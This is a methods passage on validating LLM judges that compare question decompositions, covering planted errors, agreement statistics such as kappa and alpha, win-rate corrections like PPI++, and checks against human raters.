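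Their results also show how much the score of the final answers depends on the model that answers. The table gives the F1 of the final answers on MuSiQue for lists from the four untrained models. In the last column, the answers come from a model trained specifically to answer MuSiQue questions.

| Lists written by | Llama 3.1 8B answers | Qwen 2.5 7B answers | Trained model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
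| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.580 | 0.587 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.574 | 0.581 | 0.561 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.559 | 0.578 | 0.577 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.502 | 0.562 | 0.492 |

Gemma's lists rank last in every column, but Phi's rank third in one column and first in another. Small differences between lists can therefore reflect how well the lists suit a particular answering model.

A strong answering model can also make bad decompositions look good. If it can give both films' release dates without the passages, even candidate W, which only repeats the main question, will lead to the right answer. A weaker model that relies on the passages gives a better test.

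Han and Gardent supplied the supporting passages from the datasets, so a failed search could not make a good list of sub-questions look bad. But this also hides cases where a sub-question is too vague for a search to find the right page.

Luck adds more noise, especially when a question has only two possible answers. Suppose a good list leads to the right film 90% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. If the results are independent, only the good list succeeds in 45% of pairs, and only the bad list succeeds in 5%. A perfect judge, which always prefers the good list, would therefore match the answers in only 90% of the pairs where one list succeeds and the other fails.

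Candidate Y's wrong sub-question still leads to the right film. Because X and Y both succeed, the check excludes the pair, so a judge's score is the same whether it correctly prefers X or wrongly prefers Y. Adding more questions can't remove this limit.

A researcher can recover some of these cases by choosing questions where a near miss changes the answer. If the other film had come out in late 2009, the production year of *The Book of Eli*, Y would give the same year for both films and no way to choose between them. MuSiQue also includes answers to its reference sub-questions, so a researcher can compare intermediate answers as well as final ones. This again depends partly on a reference list, because someone has to decide which sub-questions match the reference ones.

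### Accurate judges and useful judges

A judge's less accurate scores can still be more useful for training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* trained small models on judges' scores for medical and scientific answers. In one set of experiments, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Training on the ratings produced better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. But GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where the researchers compared them.

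The likely reason is that finer ratings produce fewer ties. The training method learns from differences in score between responses to the same question, so it learns nothing when every response gets the same score. Better results after training therefore don't show that the judge's verdicts were more accurate. The study used no human raters for either measurement. Three stronger models supplied the correct verdicts by majority vote, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also scored the trained models' answers.

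In another experiment, the judge chose the best of several responses from a model that received no further training. Its choice scored higher than a single response in all 32 settings. The average gain was 7.8 points when it chose from four responses and 17.2 points when it chose from 40.

This design would work well for decompositions. A model could write eight lists for each question, and the judge could choose one. Suppose the fixed answering model is right 50% of the time with an average list and 58% with the judge's choice, and for 70% of the questions at least one of the eight lists leads it to the right answer. The judge has gained 8 of a possible 20 points, though some of those 20 points will come from lucky answers that no judge could predict. This measures how useful the judge is for picking lists, but it has the same limitation as before for lists like Y.

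### What RISE measured

Two other results from He and colleagues involve GPT-4o as an evaluator. In the first, the trained model's agreement with GPT-4o about which sub-questions to keep rose between the first and fourth rounds, from 64.7% to 79.3% on HotpotQA and from 60.0% to 78.0% on MuSiQue, in addition to the rise on 2WikiMultihopQA.

The researchers treated GPT-4o's decisions as correct, so these figures show only how closely the model matched GPT-4o. If both kept "What is the production year of *The Book of Eli*?", that would count as a success. The samples also came from each round's own data, so some of the increase could come from easier cases in later rounds.

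The second result does use known answers. It is the breakdown behind GPT-4o's accuracy of about 79% in judging its own answers to the starting questions:

| | GPT-4o accepted | GPT-4o rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 32.58% | 9.71% |
| Wrong answers | 11.21% | 46.50% |

Of GPT-4o's answers, 57.71% were wrong. It accepted about 19% of these wrong answers (11.21% of all its answers) and rejected about 23% of its correct ones. The model trained with RISE accepted about 37% of its own wrong answers, so GPT-4o was considerably better at spotting mistakes.

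Neither result validates the pairwise rubric. In the first, GPT-4o judged one sub-question at a time, and its judgments were correct by definition. In the second, it checked answers rather than decompositions. It did not compare two lists or score sequencing or conciseness in either task. Planting errors in a few hundred of the lists that He and colleagues already had would have tested those abilities directly.

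### Judging questions the judge can't answer

GPT-4o got more than half of the RISE starting questions wrong, so it is unclear whether it can assess decompositions of questions it can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for ordinary answers in *No Free Labels*. They collected 1,200 responses to 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and three people marked each response as correct or incorrect. Model judges then compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, in both orders.

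The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If pₒ is the share of verdicts that match and pₑ is the share expected to match by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge received either no reference answer, its own answer or one written by a person. Questions that the judge had answered correctly were separated from the rest.

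| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Without a reference answer, both judges were much worse at judging questions they had got wrong themselves. A correct reference answer removed almost all of this difference. Giving a judge its own wrong answer didn't help and may have made its judgments worse, although the margins of error in those rows are too wide to be sure.

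The reference answer has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, deliberately wrong references lowered kappa from 0.46 to 0.21, while references taken from unrelated questions did not lower it. Wrong references also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers they checked in MT-Bench were incorrect or inconsistent.

GPT-4o's results may understate what newer judges can do. On the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, Wang, Liu and colleagues list accuracies of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 73.4% for a Qwen3 model that they trained on both verdicts and reasons. They didn't test whether the trained model could answer those questions itself.

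Judging a decomposition often takes less knowledge than answering the question, because the wording of a sub-question alone can show that it asks for the wrong fact. But some questions don't state which facts matter. To decide whether *The Book of Eli* could have won an Oscar at the ceremony in early 2010, a model has to know whether eligibility depends on when a film was made or when it reached cinemas. A judge that doesn't know the rule can't tell which decomposition asks for the right year.

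The correct final answer is also less useful here than it was to Krumdick and colleagues' judges. Telling the judge that *The Book of Eli* is the later film doesn't help it choose between X and Y, because both lead to that answer. It could even do harm if the judge then rates any list that reaches the right film as good. The intermediate facts are more useful, because a judge given the release years can see that Y has no question about one of them.

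To test whether the judge needs to know the answers to assess the lists, a researcher can first ask it to answer each main question on its own, then split the planted-error results by whether it answered correctly. If detection is much lower for the questions it got wrong, it makes sense to rerun those pairs with verified intermediate facts in the prompt. If detection is similar for both groups, the judge probably doesn't need the answers.

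## Checking the judge against human raters

Planted errors show whether a judge detects faults that a researcher thought of in advance. They show less about how well it compares ordinary pairs, where nobody knows beforehand which list is better. To check that, researchers need people to compare some of the same pairs.

No published study seems to compare a judge's pairwise verdicts on decompositions with human ones. Wolfson and colleagues checked outputs by hand, but they assessed whether each one matched a reference in meaning, not which of two was better. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other material, such as chatbot answers and essays.

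### Setting up the comparison

A reasonable procedure is:

1. Draw at least 100 pairs at random from those the judge has compared. Then draw another 50 close pairs, such as those on which the judge changed its verdict when the lists switched places, and keep them separate.
2. Find at least three raters who can answer the main questions themselves with the source passages in front of them.
3. Give them the same rubric as the judge, including any rule for combining the scores.
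4. Print all the lists in one format, and hide both the judge's verdicts and the version that wrote each list.
5. Put the two lists in random order, separately for each rater.
6. Ask for a score on every criterion and then a verdict, with ties allowed.
7. Measure how well the raters agree with each other before looking at the judge's results.

If each comparison takes three minutes, three raters need about 22 hours in total for 150 pairs.

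The close pairs need separate results because they are harder than the pairs the judge usually compares. Suppose the judge disagrees with the raters on 25 of the 100 random pairs and 22 of the 50 close ones. Pooling them gives a disagreement rate of 31%, which is too high for the random pairs, the kind behind the win rate, where the rate is 25%. Brocai and Becker recommend accounting for pair difficulty when reporting agreement. They also warn that asking raters how close two texts are assumes that people can tell, so finding close pairs by checking whether the judge's verdict changes with the order is only a makeshift solution.

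The raters' knowledge matters because people may, like GPT-4o, be worse at judging questions they can't answer themselves. A simple way to screen candidate raters is to have each one answer ten of the main questions.

Raters usually work through a few practice pairs first, and they will ask questions the rubric doesn't cover, such as whether a duplicate counts as an unnecessary sub-question. The researcher should add each answer to the rubric and rerun the judge with the revised version, so that the raters and the judge follow the same rules.

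The tie option matters because, as *BayesJudge* (Zhang et al.) proves, forced choices can't reveal how many pairs the raters found equal. If raters have to pick a winner and choose the newer version's list 60% of the time, they may have a real preference on every pair. But the recorded choices would be the same if they preferred the newer list on 30% of pairs and the older on 20%, found the other half equal, and split those 60/40.

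### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

In this invented example, the judge and the majority of three raters have each picked a winner in 100 random pairs, with no ties.

| | Raters prefer newer version | Raters prefer older version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers newer version | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Judge prefers older version | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of pairs with the same verdict, here 75%. Some of those matches would occur by chance. If the judge and the raters kept their overall preferences but chose without looking at the lists, they would agree on 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 53% of pairs. Cohen's kappa is therefore

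κ = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47.

The judge's agreement with the human raters is a little less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With only 100 pairs, the 95% intervals are wide: about 66% to 82% for percent agreement and about 0.29 to 0.65 for kappa.

Percent agreement is most misleading when one outcome is very common. If the judge and the raters each prefer the newer version 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs by chance. The same problem affects single criteria. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash assessed 100 computer-written chatbot conversations. Its verdicts on response length matched the reference labels 81% of the time, but it identified only 14% of the responses labelled as verbose. The reference labels were also computer-written, and a second round of labelling on 50 conversations matched them with an average kappa of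 0.69, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly every list satisfies a criterion. Suppose two raters each give 98 of 100 lists a 3 for order and the other two a 2, but they give the 2s to different lists. They agree on 96% of the lists, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The sample contains too few badly ordered lists to show whether the raters can recognise one, so the low kappa doesn't mean they are bad raters. Planting ordering errors in some lists would provide more cases to test them on.

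Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The expected disagreement is calculated from all 200 verdicts in the example, of which 125 favour the newer version and 75 the older. Two verdicts drawn at random from this pool would differ 47.1% of the time. The observed disagreement is 25%, so alpha is 1 − 0.25 / 0.471 = 0.47, the same as kappa after rounding.

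Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also treat a 3 and a 1 as a bigger disagreement than a 3 and a 2, which suits criterion scores. The researcher should calculate it for the raters alone, once for the verdicts and once for each criterion. If the raters' alpha is 0.7 for sufficiency but only 0.1 for simplicity, the rubric is probably why the judge disagrees with them about simplicity.

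### Correcting the win rate

In the example, the judge's errors favor the newer version overall. When the raters prefer the newer version, the judge agrees in 50 of 60 pairs, or 83.3%. When they prefer the older version, it agrees in only 25 of 40, or 62.5%, and picks the newer version in the other 37.5%. If two versions were equally good, this judge would give the newer one a win rate of 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 0.375, or about 60%.

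In the earlier swap test example, the newer version won 84 of the 140 pairs on which the judge was consistent, which is exactly 60%. To correct such figures, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

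Here p is the judge's win rate for the newer version, q₁ is how often the judge is right when the raters prefer the newer version, and q₀ is how often it is right when they prefer the older one. With the error rates from the table,

θ = (0.60 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.833 − 1) = 0.49.

The apparent improvement has vanished, but the corrected figure is very uncertain. Its variance is approximately

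[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of pairs in the judge's win rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled pairs in which the raters prefer the newer and the older version. With n = 140, m₁ = 60 and m₀ = 40, and with the adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples, the 95% interval runs from 21% to 75%. Even if the judge compared an unlimited number of pairs, the interval would still run from 28% to 68%, because the error rates come from only 100 labels.

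The formula treats the raters' verdicts as correct and requires the judge to be better than chance (q₀ + q₁ > 1). It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on labelled and unlabelled pairs. In this example, the 100 labelled pairs must come from those on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, because the 60% includes only those pairs. To include ties, a researcher can replace the two error rates with a three-by-three table.

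### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's win rate on the unlabelled pairs and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones, without estimating the two error rates separately. In the table, the judge gives the newer version 65 wins and the raters give it 60, so the judge overstates the newer version's win rate by 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points from the judge's 60% win rate on the unlabelled pairs gives an estimate of 55%.

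A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the raters' own win rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

θ = raters' win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on unlabelled pairs − judge's win rate on labelled pairs).

The value of λ depends on how well the judge's preferences predict the raters'. The raters prefer the newer version in 77% of the pairs where the judge also prefers it (50 of 65) and in 29% of the pairs where the judge doesn't (10 of 35). Multiplying the difference, 0.48, by the share of pairs that have no labels, 140 out of 240, gives λ = 0.28. The estimate is 60% + 0.28 × (60% − 65%), or about 59%.

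| Method | Newer version's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 60% | 52% to 68% |
| Error-rate correction | 49% | 21% to 75% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 55% | 42% to 68% |
| PPI++ | 59% | 50% to 68% |
| Raters alone, 100 pairs | 60% | 50% to 70% |

The corrected estimates differ because the two methods adjust for a 5-point gap differently. The judge preferred the newer version in 65% of the labelled pairs but only 60% of the others. The error-rate correction enlarges this gap to 11 points, as if it were a real difference between the two sets, while PPI++ shrinks it to about 1 point, as if most of it were due to chance. With samples this small, chance could easily produce a 5-point gap.

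The choice between PPI++ and the error-rate correction depends on how the labelled pairs were selected. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPI++ is more precise when the labelled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the true win rate differs between the labelled and unlabelled sets. The error-rate correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. For a RISE-style comparison, it is usually better to draw the labelled pairs at random and use PPI++.

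Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judged three pairs of chatbots. The researchers corrected the results with users' votes on a random 10% of comparisons (41 to 49 votes per pair), and repeated this with 1,000 random samples. In three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the users' actual win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The error-rate correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which ruled out little of the possible range.

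In the invented example, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, PPI++ would only make the 100 human labels as informative as about 128. Lee and colleagues derive a condition that a judge must meet before the error-rate correction can beat using the same number of human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of pairs must be right at least 85% of the time to meet it. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena did, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the material matters as much as the judge.

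A researcher who has paid for 100 labels should therefore report the raters' own win rate next to the corrected one. The judge is still useful for the swap test, the length checks and the criterion scores, which all need more comparisons than people can easily make.

### Reusing the labels

RISE has four comparisons between successive versions, and labelling 100 pairs for each takes 400 labels. Measuring the judge's error rates only on the first two versions would take 100 labels, but reusing those rates for the other comparisons assumes that they stay the same.

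*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. The study measures a judge's quality with q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge that guesses, 1 for a perfect judge and 0.46 in the example above. The error-rate correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

Fiedler had two judges mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, one comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. In a simulation where J differed by 0.3 between two models, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

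These judges marked single answers rather than choosing between two, so the figures don't carry over directly. But the same thing could happen between versions of one model. If later versions write more similar lists, the judge will probably make more errors on them. If only one comparison involves a big change in length, a judge that favours short lists will have different error rates there. Labelling some pairs from every comparison lets the researcher check whether J is stable. Fiedler warns that a difference indistinguishable from zero doesn't prove J is stable, especially with few labels.

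### Whether the judge can replace a rater

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on MT-Bench slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. This kind of comparison is fair only if the judge is compared with individual raters rather than with their majority vote. Suppose three raters and a judge are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. Two raters then agree on 68% of pairs. The majority of the three is right more often than any one rater, so the judge agrees with it on 74% of pairs and appears to outperform the raters, even though it is only as accurate as each of them.

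Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this by comparing the judge with one rater at a time:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each pair, find how many of the remaining raters the judge agrees with, and how many the left-out rater agrees with.
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the left-out rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge.
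4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the lower cost of a judge, and is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every rater and adjust for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

For example, if an expert does at least as well as the judge on 90% of pairs, the judge must do at least as well as the expert on significantly more than 70% of them. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

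Calderon and colleagues tested six models as judges on ten collections. On MT-Bench, none of the models won against any of the three experts. This includes GPT-4o, which matched the majority verdict 68% of the time. The 2023 comparison excludes ties and the newer test includes them, so the two results don't directly conflict. The average MT-Bench item in the newer study also had only about two human ratings, so leaving out one rater left very little to compare the judge with, which may partly explain why the models failed.

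*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't need the same people to rate every item, which helps when raters divide the questions between them. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04, so alpha with the judge included has to stay reliably above 0.56.

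Across 18 models and 20 collections, the judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, or 47% when each judge used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing in 16 of the 20 collections. Success depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed in a collection of restaurant reviews, but none did in one about persuasion. About 100 items were often enough.

The researchers could check the test itself on a collection of images with known labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the human raters, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

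Passing is meaningful only if the raters agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that guessed at random began to pass when the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. Most of their collections of pairwise preferences between computer-generated outputs fell short of 0.2, and MultiPref reached only 0.28. Raters may agree more about decompositions, because whether a list includes a question about a needed fact is less a matter of taste, but nobody has measured this.

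A judge that passes the check against human raters can replace one rater on a panel. But we can't tell from its agreement with the panel whether its errors favour the newer version, so the win rate may still need correcting.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

All of these calculations assume that each pair has one correct verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study what happens when this assumption fails. They call a rating task indeterminate if a careful rater could defend more than one answer.

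For example, the RISE rubric has no rule for weighing candidate Y's wrong year against candidate Z's unnecessary question, so a rater could defend either verdict. Suppose 30 of 100 pairs are like this, and the raters always choose the more complete list in these pairs while the judge always chooses the shorter one. Agreement then can't exceed 70%, even if the judge never breaks a rule. Another judge could agree with the raters on these pairs and score higher, despite making real mistakes on others.

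Guerdan and colleagues tested this by having five commercial models rate whether online comments were toxic. The judge chosen by the usual methods performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen by methods that allowed for several reasonable answers. They also point out that the same problem affects prediction-powered inference, because it treats the raters' forced choices as the truth.

Raters can be asked for a forced choice, where they pick one answer, or a response set, where they mark every answer they consider reasonable. For decompositions, a rater could mark "first", "second", "tie" or any combination. Marking "tie" means that the lists are equally good, while marking both "first" and "second" means that the rubric could support either as the winner. If raters often mark both, the combination rule needs more work before anyone compares judges.

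Experts can also disagree when the grading rules have a gap. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions under the official grading rules. The examiners' alpha was only 0.36. On two of the three questions it was 0.75, so the low overall figure came from the five answers to the third question. For that question, the rules don't specify how to grade a correct conclusion that leaves out a decisive legal provision. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

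None of the 26 models reproduced the third examiner's reading, and 22 scored in or near the range of the other two. Three leading models reached an alpha of 0.77 among themselves, much higher than the examiners' alpha. This doesn't make them better graders, because they had mostly converged on one of two defensible readings. The sample is tiny, but the result is a good reason to look at where raters disagree as well as how much. If most disagreements about decompositions involve the same kind of trade-off, adding one sentence to the rubric may help more than finding new raters.

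### Rules that only the raters know

Raters may also agree with each other because they share an unwritten convention, which a judge given only the rubric has no access to.

This may explain a result that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested three language models and two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. All five received the same rubrics for nine collections with human ratings. On each of the seven collections that mostly used graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones. For ratings of AI assistants' replies, the average kappa was 0.66 among the three language models and one of the decision models, and 0.31 between these four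 judges and the human labels.

The gap was especially large for essays by English learners. Human raters gave 36% of their scores in the top two levels, while none of the three language models gave more than 4.2% there. The raters may have shared expectations of learners that the rubric didn't mention.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe this explanation as exploratory. They inferred the possible conventions from the judges' errors and didn't test whether adding them to the rubric would help. One result also counts against it. A decision model called the Decider was given the same rubric and matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the human raters matched one another (51.4%). It may have learned something the rubric left out from its training on a large collection of labelled examples, but the study can't confirm that.

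Conventions like these could easily arise with decompositions. Raters who have worked with Break are used to lists that end with a comparison step, so they might consider candidate X incomplete because it has none. The revised rubric doesn't require that step, so the judge would give X full marks and appear wrong.

A researcher can look for conventions missing from the rubric by asking the raters to explain 20 or 30 of their disagreements with the judge. If the same unwritten rule keeps coming up, it should go into the rubric, or the raters should stop using it. The researcher then needs to measure agreement on new pairs, because a rule written to fix particular disagreements will almost certainly fix those.

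### When the raters are biased

Human raters can be biased too. If raters favour short lists for no good reason and the judge does the same, they will agree, and a correction based on the raters' verdicts will leave the bias in place. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that bias shared by humans and models limits every test that relies on human ratings.

Researchers can still measure many of these biases. Because the order is random for each rater, researchers can count how often each rater picks the first list. They can also compare the raters' verdicts on lists of equal length, as they would for a judge, and plant about ten errors in the raters' pairs. A rater who repeatedly misses wrong attributes, such as the production year in candidate Y, isn't a reliable standard for sufficiency.

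Zhang and colleagues go further and estimate the biases of raters and judges together. Their model includes the term for a judge's position bias. It also gives each rater a table of probabilities for reporting a win for either candidate or a tie, given the underlying verdict. On synthetic data with preset biases, the method estimated those biases accurately. On real ratings of summaries, it found different patterns for experts and crowdworkers without using information about which raters belonged to which group. But it assumes that raters are more likely to report the underlying verdict than any particular alternative. It has no outside source of correct verdicts, so it can't detect an error that everyone makes.

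Even careful, unbiased raters may be measuring the wrong thing. Brocai and Becker note that the teachers in one of their collections rated how easy a text would be for students, not how well the students understood it. Similarly, raters can judge which decomposition looks better without knowing which one would help a model find the answer. The check with known answers measures that help more directly, so it is worth running on the same pairs. If the decompositions that raters prefer don't lead to more correct answers, the researcher should read those pairs to see whether the raters, the answering model or luck is responsible.
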